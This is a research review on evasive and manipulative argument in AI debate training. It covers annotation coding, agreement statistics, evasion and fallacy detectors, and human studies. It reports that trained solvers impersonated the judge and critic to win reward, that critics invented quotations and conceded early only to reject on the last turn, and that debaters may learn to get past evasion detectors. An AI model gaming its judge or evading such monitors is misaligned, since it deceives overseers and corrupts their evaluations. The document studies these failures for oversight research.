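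To see whether the solver was exploiting the judge, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the verdicts matched the reference answers. Let TP be the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

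The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge, around 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for a judge that is always wrong. In an invented example, 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.63. Later in training, the judge accepts 68 of the correct solutions but rejects only 5 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only from 85% to 73%, but the MCC falls to 0.25 because the judge now barely distinguishes correct solutions from wrong ones.

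In format A, the solver's reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and the solver's accuracy also fell after an early peak. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for matching the reference answers.

### What solvers wrote before anyone objected

Without an opponent, the solver learned to write text impersonating the judge or the critic. About 90% of its outputs contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Over the same period, the judge's own evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

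In one example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the solver must count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver answers 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are still on the pile. This assumes that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first. But the secretary may have typed it before lunch, or it may arrive when part of the pile has gone. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over all the choices gives 704. The solver's text never considers this. Instead, it approves each step in the critic's name and concludes, "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws," though no critic took part. It also contains similar lines for the judge and the remark "Easy win," and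 the real judge accepted 128.

This text is about the participants and the verdict, so it's on the meta-level, and it's a clear case of judge hacking. It isn't evasion in the test's sense, because nobody had refuted the solver. The same is true of declaring the problem itself flawed, another habit Kenton and colleagues noticed in format A.

With a critic added, the impersonation disappeared from the solver's late-stage behaviour, though the solver still occasionally declared a problem flawed. This resembles the 2019 debaters' complaints about the question, but the timing is different. In AB the solver speaks only once, before the critic, so its complaint can at most be an attempt to head off a critique.

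The complaint also contradicts the solver's instructions, which include the line "All questions are solvable." Neither the judge's prompts nor the critic's contain this line, so the judge lacked the information that would have let it dismiss the complaint at once. The reward rules strictly penalized a solution without a final answer in the required format, so even a solver that had found a real misprint had to name an answer. It could do this fairly by stating the problem as it read it and then answering that version. The warning sign in the test is a solver that calls the problem flawed but still presents its answer as established.

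A smaller experiment supports the idea that solvers behave differently when they have no opponent. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 20 solutions to a coding question and selected for success with the judge, instead of training a model. More selection led to more wins and lower accuracy when there was no critic, but the effect disappeared when they added a critic round. They used only ten questions, but it would be a mistake to predict what a solver will do in a debate from what it does alone.

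### Critics that quibble and critics that bluff

One of the two main strategies the critic learned in the DeepMind study was to point out steps that the solver really had skipped or not justified, which the judge found convincing. In one debate, the solver looked for the smallest value of an expression and used a boundary value that no real numbers could reach. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

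The other strategy was to pick at the wording of the problem, for instance by asking whether the numbers should be real or complex. This can be a fair objection. If a problem asks for the sum of all solutions of x³ = 8, the answer is 2 for real numbers and 0 for complex ones. If the problem is x + 3 = 5, the distinction changes nothing. Only a critic with a fair objection can say how the answer changes. Quibbles occasionally won a few votes but rarely a majority, so this judge mostly resisted them. They also aren't evasions, because the critic has no earlier claim to protect.

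Asking the critic to be honest didn't help. The standard prompt calls it an "Honest Broker" and tells it to confirm correct solutions. A second prompt asks for the strongest evidence against the solution or, if the critic can't find a mistake, the part that most deserves the judge's attention. After training, critics behaved the same way under both prompts. They often conceded that a solution was right early in training, but hardly ever did by the end. In another experiment, researchers told the critic to mislead the judge. Before training had much effect, it was vague and pedantic about the problem statement, so models seem to try picking at the question without having to learn it.

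Word limits mattered more than the wording of the prompts. In preliminary runs without limits, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. This kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. The limits may also leave honest critics without room to explain a subtle error.

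Critics did more damage in a study by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the longer of their two formats, the solver proposes a solution, the critic responds, the solver rebuts and the critic has the last word. After about 50 training steps, the judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critics had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, for example as "not sufficient as a proof". The same decline occurred more slowly with a stronger judge, the same Qwen model.

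That complaint shifts the debate to the standard of proof. It would be fair if the critic named a missing step that might change the answer. Otherwise it can be true but irrelevant, because these problems ask for an answer, and a solution can have the right answer without being a complete proof.

In the longer format the critics also learned what Wells and colleagues call a back-stab. In its first turn the critic wrote that "the proposal appears correct", which gave the solver nothing to rebut. In its last turn, when nobody could question the change, it declared the solution incorrect. The five-question test doesn't catch this because it checks for a refutation that a debater has failed to answer, whereas the critic withholds its objection until the solver can't answer it.

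Wells and colleagues blame their format, in which the critic speaks last and gains from a rejection even when the solution is correct. Another experiment suggests that speaking last helps in debates more generally. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral and other subjective questions before an AI judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in all but one pairing of models.

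Wells and colleagues describe a single training run per condition. The solver's accuracy rose in every run, even as the judge became less reliable, so critics can exploit a judge without ruining the solutions, at least on problems like these. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, whereas their own model still had a lot to learn. This might partly explain why one judge stayed reliable and the other didn't.

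### What solvers wrote after a critique

In the DeepMind study, the solver's rebuttal in ABA is the only turn that replies to an opponent. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no advantage for ABA over AB, so Kenton and colleagues studied ABA mainly with a weakened judge. This judge had no hidden reasoning and fewer than 50 words for its verdict, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself.

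The critics took advantage of this by routinely inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, often in bold type and capitals. Nearly all the valid critiques were about copying mistakes. The solvers also used bold type and capitals in their rebuttals, along with accusatory language toward the critic.

Many of these accusations may have been fair rather than evasive. Suppose the critic quotes a line that isn't in the solution. "You made that quotation up" is about the opponent's conduct, but if it's true, the objection fails and the solution is unaffected, so it counts as an answer under the second question of the test. The judge can also check it against the transcript. "You are desperate to confuse the judge" could be just as true, but the objection would still stand. If the critic had caught a real copying mistake, a solver that responded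 with an accusation and kept its answer was evading. Kenton and colleagues describe the general tone of the rebuttals and don't separate these cases from those where the critic was bluffing.

A rebuttal can accuse the critic and still answer the critique. In one debate, the solver had correctly solved a problem about two numbers x and y, where y is three quarters of x and x^y = y^x. The critic found no error and only asked the judge to look carefully at the solver's analysis of a function, which it described as the reason x and y could differ. Under the second critic prompt, the critic is supposed to write this sort of critique when it has no mistake to report. The solver replied, "Bob misrepresents my argument," and explained that it had shown earlier, from the equations, that x and y differ. It then defended the analysis and called the critique "baseless". The reply is combative but easily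 passes the test, because the critic hadn't refuted anything, the charge of misrepresentation was accurate, and the solver addressed the mathematics anyway. It could also have added that the algebra gives x and y without the disputed analysis.

Rebuttals also helped somewhat. With the weakened judge, the MCC held up best in ABA, less well in AB and worst in A, and accuracy followed the same order. In ABA the judge seemed to return to the mathematical details. Kenton and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that extra turns help, though they admit the critiques and rebuttals weren't what they had hoped for.

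None of this shows how a human judge would have reacted. A person would probably notice if a solution included a verdict in its own favour. They might not recognise that a quotation in a long solution was invented, or keep a copying mistake in mind while the two sides accuse each other of lying.

### Debaters without training in winning

Debates are much calmer when the debaters haven't been trained to win. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue both sides of 121 claims about COVID-19, mainly to study how human judges with different prior beliefs performed. Each debate ran for three rounds. Both debaters could cite source documents, and the judge could ask questions.

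Rahman and colleagues used two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to identify persuasion strategies in the transcripts, based on a list from earlier research on talking people out of conspiracy beliefs. They counted a strategy only if both models detected it. Debaters presented conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of debates. Alternative explanations and appeals to critical thinking each appeared in roughly a quarter, and pointing to inconsistencies or fallacies in 7 or 8%. Emotional strategies such as building rapport or telling stories were rare. A single AI adviser with no opponent presented conflicting evidence less often, in 43 to 56% of sessions, so having an opponent seems to make debaters use evidence more.

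This is encouraging, but it's weak evidence about evasion. These debaters had documents to argue from, unlike the solvers and critics in the mathematics experiments, and they hadn't learned from a reward what gets past a judge. The labels also describe an argument's content, not its relation to the previous turn. If one debater shows that a study doesn't support a claim, and the other repeats the claim and cites two new studies, the reply is labeled as conflicting evidence even though the refutation still stands. Detecting this requires following the refutation through the transcript and checking how the debaters handle it in each later turn.

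## Marking a transcript for evasion

A judge who reads a debate once has to remember which objections are still unanswered. Researchers have time to keep a written record as they go through the transcript, so they can find the evasions, count how often each debater used them, and check whether the judge minded. Nobody appears to have tried the procedure proposed below on AI debates, but linguists have done something similar with court transcripts. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2025), in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, collected 3,325 questions and answers from cross-examinations in three American trials, including O.J. Simpson's. Annotators labeled a sample of the answers by what each one committed the witness to. An answer could help the witness's side, harm it, make little difference, or fail to address the question.

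In one trial, a prosecutor asked an expert witness which coercive tactics the police had used, and the witness replied that he first needed to break the interrogation down into parts. Zheng and colleagues label each turn separately, so they count this reply as no commitment, although he might have answered later. An annotator looking for level-shifting evasion also has to follow a refutation through later turns.

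### The procedure

An annotator should work in this order:

1. Split the debate into claims and number them.
2. Keep a commitment record, which is a running list of what each debater has asserted, conceded, withdrawn or left unanswered.
3. Mark each standing refutation and the claim it attacks.
4. Code the debater's next reply as an answer, a concession, a fair level shift, an evasion or silence.
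5. Follow the refutation to the end of the debate, to see whether the debater returns to it or uses the refuted claim again.

The annotator shouldn't know which debater is honest or who won, because it's tempting to see evasion in whatever the losing side wrote.

The first step can use Krabbe and van Laar's division of an argument into a standpoint, one or more reasons, and a connection premise, which is the claim that the reasons are enough to establish the standpoint. Speakers often leave the connection premise out, but the annotator should write it down because an opponent may attack it. In the ice debate, the dishonest debater's standpoint is that the water level rises. The reasons are that the ice sinks lower once the air escapes and that it then displaces more water. The unstated connection premise is that the extra displacement raises the level.

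The commitment record needs more than one kind of entry. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) separates assertions, which a speaker must defend on request, from mere concessions, which the other side may use as premises but can't demand proof of. Suppose the dishonest debater accepts for the sake of argument that the ice weighs 90 grams. The honest debater can build on that figure, but the dishonest debater isn't evading if it fails to prove the figure when asked.

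When a debater withdraws a reason, the annotator has to decide what else is withdrawn with it. In Krabbe's example, Peter says that the skating weather will hold because, according to John, the almanac predicts it. Olga doubts the almanac, so Peter drops that argument and cites the weather reports instead. Olga then asks whether John can be trusted, which is now pointless because John's word only mattered as part of the argument from the almanac. Krabbe proposes that withdrawing a reason also removes the reasons that worked together with it and any that supported it, but not the conclusion. An annotator who follows this rule will mark every refutation of a withdrawn argument as closed and won't penalize a debater for ignoring it.

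The record should contain only what the debaters have openly said. Krabbe also recognizes hidden commitments, which others infer from a person's background or behaviour, but two annotators would probably infer different ones for an AI system.

When marking standing refutations, the annotator should leave out vague objections such as "That's implausible", which give the other side nothing to answer.

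The annotator gives each reply one of the five codes. An answer disputes some step of the refutation on the ground level, however badly. A concession accepts the refutation or withdraws the claim. A level shift is fair or evasive according to the five-question test given earlier. Silence covers any other reply that doesn't address the refutation, including a new ground-level argument about something else. It has its own code because a rule against level shifts might teach debaters to ignore refutations instead. If a reply both questions a word and answers the refutation, the annotator codes it as an answer.

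### The ice debate, coded

The table continues the invented debate for two more turns. A is the dishonest debater and B the honest one, though the annotator doesn't know this.

| Turn | Entry in the commitment record | State of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A asserts that the ice sinks lower once the air escapes, that it then displaces more water, and that the level rises. | None yet |
| 2 | B asserts that the floating ice displaces 90 cubic centimetres, that it melts into 90, and that the level stays the same. | Standing against "the level rises" |
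| 3 | A asks what "displacement" means, says that the figures prove nothing until B explains, and asserts again that the level rises. | Still standing; provisional code: evasion |
| 4 | B repeats the refutation without the word "displacement" and asks which figure is wrong. | Still standing |
| 5 | A complains that B hasn't defined its main term and asserts again that sinking ice raises the level. | Still standing; final code: evasion, with the claim reused |

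The code at turn 3 is provisional because A might still return to the figures. If A had written at turn 5 that the meltwater fills 98 cubic centimetres, the annotator would code that as an answer, despite the mistake, and reclassify turn 3 as a detour.

A trickier reply at turn 5 would be, "I accept both figures, but the ice sinks before it melts, so the level rises." Here A concedes both premises of the refutation but keeps the claim they refute. The annotator should record the figures as concessions but leave the refutation open, because A has neither withdrawn the claim nor explained why equal volumes don't give an equal level. B can now point out the inconsistency, and on Krabbe's account A must then take something back.

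### Do annotators agree?

If two people apply the codes to the same transcript and get different results, the codes are not much use. The simplest check is to count how often they agree, but some of that agreement will be luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In an example with 100 replies, both annotators call 20 evasive and 60 not evasive. Only the first annotator calls 10 of the others evasive, and only the second calls the remaining 10 evasive. They agree on 80 replies, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each annotator uses the label "evasive" 30 times. If they assigned labels at random at these rates, they would both say "evasive" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the replies and "not evasive" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, which is moderate agreement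 by a common convention.

Kappa is hard to interpret when one label is rare. Suppose the annotators agree that 5 replies are evasive and 75 are not, and again split 10 and 10 on the rest. They still agree on 80 replies, but chance agreement rises to 0.745 and kappa falls to 0.22. The share of "evasive" labels that the other annotator matched is a more direct measure. In the first case, 40 of the 60 "evasive" labels matched, or 67%. In the second, 10 of 30 did, or 33%. Researchers should report this share next to kappa, since evasions may well be rare.

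No one has measured annotator agreement on level-shifting evasion, but Ștefan and Nisioi (2026) measured it for evasive interview answers in *PolERo*. Three annotators sorted 296 replies by Romanian presidents into nine categories. Overall agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators. It was 1.00 for replies that ask for clarification, but 0.36 for deflection, where the speaker shifts the focus to a different point. In one deflection, an interviewer asks whether forests are a matter of national security, and the president replies that they are a matter of "national spirit".

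Agreement also depends on how many levels of evasiveness annotators must distinguish. For *EvasionBench*, Ma, Lin and Yang (2026) labelled company managers' answers to analysts' questions on earnings calls. A pilot with five levels gave a kappa below 0.5. With three levels, two annotators agreed on 89 of 100 answers (kappa 0.835), and 10 of the 11 disagreements involved the middle level.

Five codes for debate may therefore be too many to apply reliably, so researchers should also report agreement on the simpler choice between evasion and everything else. They should separately measure agreement on which refutations stand, because annotators who disagree about that will code the next reply differently even if they read it the same way.

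Planting a few cases with known labels also helps. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, hid eight known fallacies among the arguments that three annotators were checking, and each annotator caught six or seven. Constructed evasions like the one about ice would serve the same purpose.

### Software that detects evasive answers

Coding by hand is slow. The Romanian annotators took over a minute per reply, even though they only had to read one question and one answer. A debate experiment can produce thousands of replies, and a training run far more, so researchers would like software to do at least the first pass.

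The largest test of such software so far is a 2026 competition on political interviews, which Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) describe in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*. It uses a dataset and categories that Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2024. The data are about 3,400 questions and answers from interviews with four US presidents, plus 237 new ones for the final test. At the coarse level, a system labels each answer as a clear reply, an ambivalent reply or a clear non-reply. The fine level divides these into nine categories. An explicit answer is a clear reply. Implicit, general and partial answers, dodging and deflection are ambivalent. Declining to answer, claiming ignorance and asking for clarification are clear non-replies.

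The organizers scored systems by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. F1 combines precision (the share of a system's labels that are right) with recall (the share of real cases it finds). The best system scored 0.89 on three categories but 0.68 on nine, where the median was about 0.52. The scoring was lenient because a label counted as correct if any annotator had chosen it.

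Ștefan and Nisioi got similar results with general-purpose models. On nine categories, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 on an older English test set, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 0.68 on the Romanian one. Llama-3.3-70B, given a few examples, labelled 79.5% of the English replies as deflection. The best model Ma and colleagues tested scored 0.85 on the three levels of evasiveness in earnings calls. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the scores are probably somewhat out of date.

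The main problem is that these systems learn to recognize the kind of reply, not whether it was fair, and better scores would not solve this. "What do you mean by 'displacement'?" is a request for clarification whether or not the refutation depends on the word, and the political categories would count it as a clear non-reply in both cases. Annotators found this category the easiest to agree on, but a debate researcher would learn almost nothing from the label.

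Part of the high score on earnings calls also comes from open refusals, such as a manager saying that the company doesn't publish those details. An AI debater has little reason to refuse openly. The more subtle cases were harder. In just over half of its errors, the best model mistook a direct answer for a partly evasive one, often because the manager had hedged, as in "We do expect it to occur soon." A similar detector might penalize an honest debater for admitting uncertainty.

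Finally, a debater's reply responds to a refutation that may be several turns old, rather than to a question as in an interview. *Lie to me* (2026), a study of audio from 1,039 earnings calls, criticizes systems that treat each question and answer as independent, because evasiveness depends on what the analyst asked and how hard they pressed. To assess a debater's reply, the software would need at least the refutation, the refuted claim and the commitment record.

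Even with that context, a model may misjudge a reply's effect. Zheng and colleagues describe a flight attendant who was asked in cross-examination whether she had falsified an incident report. She replied that a colleague had once corrected one. GPT-4o identified the deflection but judged that it hurt her case, although it helped her avoid the charge.

### Software that detects fallacies

Fallacy detection looks better suited to debate, since a fallacy is by definition a bad move. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of argumentation tests, found that language models are good at spotting personal attacks but struggle with fallacies in general.

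Singh and colleagues offer an explanation. Citing a climatologist about the climate is sound and citing a talk-show host is fallacious, but both arguments follow the same pattern. The datasets used to train and test detectors contain very few sound arguments that share a pattern with a fallacy. Among 183 supposedly non-fallacious items from four datasets, annotators found only three. A detector can therefore do well by recognizing the pattern, without checking whether the person cited is a reliable authority.

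Singh and colleagues tested whether fallacy detectors respond to an argument's pattern by using a language model to write sound arguments that followed the same patterns as known fallacies. A detector trained on news comments wrongly flagged 58.9% of these arguments, compared with 16.6% of the sound comments in its original test set. As a control, the researchers also produced arguments on the same topics with the pattern of a different fallacy. The detector labelled 85.9% of these with the fallacy that matched the new pattern and 0.4% with the original one, so it was clearly following the pattern rather than the topic. Three general-purpose language models also followed the pattern, to varying degrees.

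The 58.9% depends on how the researchers wrote the arguments and on the prompt, so it isn't an estimate of the error rate in normal use. When they asked the three language models whether an argument was fallacious, without naming the fallacy, the models flagged the new arguments less often than the original sound ones.

A detector for level-shifting evasion could easily go wrong in the same way, by flagging every reply that asks for a definition. Researchers could check for this by pairing the same reply with two refutations. For example, "As much by weight, or by volume?" is a fair reply to the careless version of the ice argument but an evasive reply to the repaired one. A detector that is given only the reply must label both cases the same, and one that flags both doesn't distinguish evasion from a fair objection.

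Such pairs may also help with training. In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh added 703 pairs of closely matched sound and fallacious arguments to a detector's training data. On 300 examples from Reddit, the share of sound arguments it wrongly flagged fell from 64% to 26.7%. This is a large improvement, but wrongly flagging a quarter of sound arguments would still be a nuisance in a debate.

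### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector catches 80% of evasions and wrongly flags only 10% of other replies. In 1,000 replies, 100 are evasive and 900 are not. The detector flags 80 of the 100 and 90 of the 900. Of its 170 flags, 90 are wrong, so a flagged reply is slightly more likely to be innocent than evasive. If p is the share of replies that are evasive, s the share of evasions the detector catches and f the share of other replies it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

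ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

With the numbers above, the share of flagged replies that are evasive is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. If a third of all replies were evasive, the same detector would give 80%. The proportion of evasive replies in the test set therefore matters when reading published scores. Ma and colleagues tested on equal numbers of direct, intermediate and fully evasive answers, but they cite an earlier estimate that only about 11% of analysts' questions get no answer. Nobody knows the proportion for AI debates, and it may change a lot during training.

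One remedy is to run the detector only on replies to a standing refutation, since the others can't be level-shifting evasions by definition. If 250 of the 1,000 replies qualify, including all 100 evasions, a detector with the same error rates would correctly flag 80 replies and wrongly flag 15.

That is probably too optimistic, because a detector is most likely to wrongly flag fair level shifts, and these also mostly come after refutations. Suppose the 90 wrong flags consist of 50 out of 100 fair level shifts and 40 out of 800 other replies. If the 250 selected replies include all 100 fair level shifts, there will be about 52 wrong flags instead of 15, and only 60% of the flags will be right. A debater with a fair objection would also have a 50% chance of being flagged, even though the average error rate is only 10%. Researchers should therefore report the error rate on fair level shifts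 separately.

### What else can go wrong

The procedure treats a refutation as standing even if it is mistaken. A critic could exploit this by making more specific but false objections than the debater has room to answer, so that the annotator marks the debater as silent on several. This is a realistic worry because critics in the DeepMind experiment learned to invent quotations when the judge was weak. Once the replies are coded, someone who knows the subject should check which refutations were sound, and researchers should count unanswered sound refutations separately from unanswered false ones. Annotators can also introduce errors themselves, by marking a refutation of something the debater never asserted or has already withdrawn.

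Evasion can also extend over several turns, none of which looks evasive on its own. The debater in the 2019 experiments who used "the iceberg" in two senses gave a plausible clarification each time. A debater might also promise to address the figures after settling the definition, argue about the definition for two turns, and then treat the figures as already dealt with. To catch this, the annotator has to code each reply and also give each refutation a final code at the end of the debate. For a case like the iceberg, the commitment record should also include which meaning each claim relied on.

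The hardest problem arises if developers use the detector in training. Debaters that lose reward for flagged replies will learn to avoid flags, possibly without learning to answer refutations. No experiment appears to have tested this for evasion, but one would expect it from systems that learn to exploit judges. A debater might dispute an unimportant digit so that its reply counts as an answer, switch to an irrelevant ground-level point, or withdraw a claim and later restate it in different words.

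Developers could check whether debaters are learning to get past the detector by having people mark evasions in a random sample of replies throughout training, without using their marks as a reward. If the detector finds fewer and fewer evasions while people find as many as before, the debaters have learned to get past it. The sample has to include replies the detector didn't flag, because those will contain the new forms of evasion.

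### Flags for the judge or automatic penalties?

A detector's output can go to the judge as a warning, or it can directly reduce the debater's reward. A penalty doesn't depend on the judge's attention, and it can apply to every debate in a training run, including those with AI judges. The detector doesn't have to be right every time. In the example above, an evasion has an 80% chance of a penalty and an ordinary reply only 5%, so over many debates a debater would still learn that evasion lowers its reward.

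A fair level shift has a 50% chance of being penalized as evasion. A debater can avoid most of that risk by replying on the ground level, even when the refutation rests on an ambiguous word. After enough training with these error rates, honest debaters might stop pointing out that a question is badly posed, even though the judge needs them to.

A wrong flag does less damage than a wrong penalty, because the judge can overrule it. But the judge has to look into each flag, and if more than half are wrong, a busy judge may start to ignore them. A judge who trusts them too much would in effect apply the penalty by hand. Leaving the word "evasion" out of the flag would probably help. The software could instead display the refutation next to the reply, with a neutral note such as "Neither figure has been disputed". The judge can check this note against the transcript, even without knowing whether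 the word "displacement" matters.

Thomas and colleagues warn against using their systems' labels as stand-alone evidence about politicians, and the same caution makes sense for debaters. Developers who want penalties could have people review the flagged replies and penalize only the evasions that the reviewers confirm. In the example, the reviewers would read 170 replies instead of 1,000. This would protect most fair objections, but the 20 evasions that the detector missed would go unpunished. If agreement between reviewers had a kappa of 0.52, many of the penalties would also be open to dispute.

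## How well people notice dodges and fallacies

Judges need this kind of help only if they miss evasions on their own. In the closest evidence, psychologists tested whether listeners notice when a politician answers the wrong question, and argumentation theorists asked people to rate fallacies in short dialogues. No participant in these experiments judged an AI debate or tracked a standing refutation.

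### Answering a different question

Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, showed 333 people a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. For some viewers, the second speaker was asked about health care, and for others, about illegal drugs. He gave the same answer in both versions, about Americans who can't afford health care. Afterwards the viewers tried to identify which of four questions he had been asked.

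Among viewers told only to pay attention, 88% picked the right question when the answer fitted it, but only 39% did when the question was about drugs. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Of all the viewers who saw the dodge, 40% believed the question had been about health care.

Rogers and Norton think listeners spend most of their attention on forming an impression of the speaker. When asked to concentrate on how they felt about the speakers, 25% of viewers remembered the question about drugs, compared with 69% of those asked to check whether the speakers answered their questions.

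Cruder dodges are easier to notice. In a second study, 243 people heard an audio version. Among those who heard the speaker dodge a question about the War on Terror, 70% remembered the question, compared with 54% for the drugs question. They also rated him lower, at 2.75 on a 1-to-6 scale combining liking, trust, honesty and ability, compared with 3.28 after the subtler dodge of the drugs question and 3.46 when he answered the question asked. The last two scores don't differ significantly, so the study didn't detect any harm to his rating from the subtler dodge. In a third study, with 275 people, a fluent dodge scored higher (3.24) than a relevant answer full of pauses and "um"s (2.78).

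In the fourth study, the most encouraging for anyone designing a debate, 88% of viewers remembered the drugs question when its text stayed on the screen during the answer, against 39% without the text. Rogers and Norton warn that the captions in real television debates are often too vague to help in this way. If the caption only reads "the economy", a speaker can answer a different question about the economy and still seem to be on topic.

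Remembering a question isn't quite the same as noticing a dodge, though. A viewer might remember the question and consider the answer close enough, and people remember a question better when they can see its text throughout the answer, whatever they think of the speaker. The rates also vary between studies. The same clip gave 39% in two of them and 67% in another, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate of how many dodges people miss.

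### Accusations of evasion

Fradera (2017) describes experiments by David Clementson in which an actor played a politician in a news interview. In some versions he dodged one question, either by switching topics or by saying "no comment". Groups of 200 students and 200 older Americans both rated him less trustworthy when he dodged. This probably doesn't contradict Rogers and Norton, because "no comment" is hard to miss and switching topics may be closer to their crude dodge than to their subtle one.

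Listeners often become suspicious only when someone else prompts them. *Effects of partisan bias on perceptions of evasion* (Clementson and Xie, 2020) applies truth-default theory to political interviews. According to this theory, people tend to believe what they hear until something triggers their suspicion, such as a reporter's challenge, and they are especially inclined to believe members of their own group. In an AI debate, the honest debater would have to point out the evasion, as a reporter does in an interview.

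But a false accusation can trigger suspicion too. In one experiment in *The power of political journalists as deception detectors*, a politician was falsely accused of evasion. The 259 voters reacted in much the same way whether or not the politician refuted the accusation, except for those who found the politician's manner either very deceptive or hardly deceptive at all. If judges behave similarly, an honest debater accused of evasion for asking a fair question about a word may gain little by explaining why the question was fair. However, a judge with a transcript can check the accusation more easily than someone watching an interview.

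### Which fallacies people find unreasonable

Noticing a move is a separate problem from disapproving of it. *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2009) reports more than a decade of experiments on whether ordinary people share the norms of pragma-dialectics. The participants, mostly Dutch high-school students without training in argumentation, read short dialogues and rated the last contribution from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), with 4 as neutral. Only some of the dialogues broke a rule of critical discussion.

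The table gives average scores for some of the moves they tested. The right-hand column has the scores for the sound contributions in the same experiments.

| Move | Fallacy | Sound contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening the other party directly | 1.86 | 5.41 |
| Shifting the burden of proof | 2.37 | 4.51 |
| Treating a failure to prove a claim as proof of the opposite | 2.56 | 5.56 |
| Declaring a standpoint taboo | 2.79 | 5.14 |
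| Insulting the opponent | 2.91 | 5.29 |
| Presenting a standpoint as self-evident | 3.04 | 4.68 |
| Warning of a slippery slope | 3.31 | 5.31 |
| Appealing to pity | 3.86 | 5.06 |
| Casting suspicion on the opponent's motives | 3.89 | 5.29 |
| Rejecting a claim because its consequences are unwelcome | 3.92 | 4.39 |
| Replying "you do it too" | 4.45 | 5.29 |

People clearly disapproved of most of these fallacies but rated the last four near or above the midpoint. The fallacy about unwelcome consequences resembles reduction to absurdity, a sound form of argument that shows a claim is false by deriving something false from it. Participants could hardly tell the two apart.

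In one experiment, reactions to "you do it too" depended on the setting. It scored 4.17 in conversations at home and 4.33 in political debates, but 2.83 in scientific discussions. An AI debater would be doing the same if it answered a refutation with "You haven't defined your terms either." Whether a judge accepts this might depend on whether the debate feels more like politics or science.

Because the researchers had written these dialogues themselves, they repeated part of the work with real letters to newspapers, which 100 college students rated. Insults again scored far below sound arguments. Letters that used "you do it too" scored 4.77, which was not significantly lower than the 5.10 for sound letters.

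### Refusing to defend a claim

The experiments most relevant to level-shifting are on the burden of proof. In one example of shifting the burden, a speaker says a friend is a little bit sneaky and, when asked why, replies, "Explain to me why he isn't then." A speaker can also evade the burden by calling the claim obvious ("Well, that's logical, isn't it?") or by vouching for it personally ("I promise you the economy will pick up again within a year"). In the largest of these experiments, with 154 participants, personal guarantees scored 3.29 when phrased as a promise and 2.77 when phrased as a request for trust. They scored above 5 when the speaker was in a position to give the guarantee, as when a florist promised that flowers would stay fresher in the van.

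When a speaker shifted the burden of proof, about three quarters of the participants asked to explain their ratings could say more or less what was wrong, often in words close to "whoever claims something has to prove it". When a speaker called a claim self-evident, barely a third could state that rule. Nobody stated it when a speaker personally guaranteed a claim, although most of the comments that made sense showed some grasp of the problem. Van Eemeren and colleagues conclude that the dialogues had prompted the rule. Someone who reads "you prove it then" only has to turn the phrase around to state it, but a judge gets no such prompt from a debater that asks what "displacement" means.

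Another experiment tested how people rate speakers who protect a claim by rewording it. One speaker says that the French are hedonists, hears that Jean and Pierre are always complaining, and replies that the French are hedonists "by nature", so that no counterexample can count. This reply scored 2.93, while the fair alternative of narrowing the claim, for instance to typical cases, scored 4.76. That difference would favor an honest debater that narrows its answer to fresh water after an objection about sea water. However, the researchers distrust the result because the 38 students seem to have guessed what the experiment was about, and two of them changed the stereotypes, turning "The French are hedonists" into "The Dutch are stingy".

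In all these dialogues only one side had a claim to defend. AI debates are closer to what pragma-dialectics calls a mixed dispute, where both sides do. Van Eemeren and colleagues had 50 people rate dialogues in which one side of a mixed dispute refused to give reasons and demanded them from the other. These refusals scored about 2.6. It made no difference whether the disputed claim was widely accepted, such as "Everybody needs a holiday from time to time", or open to doubt. The researchers suspected that the dialogues, at four turns, were too long for people to take the content of the claims into account.

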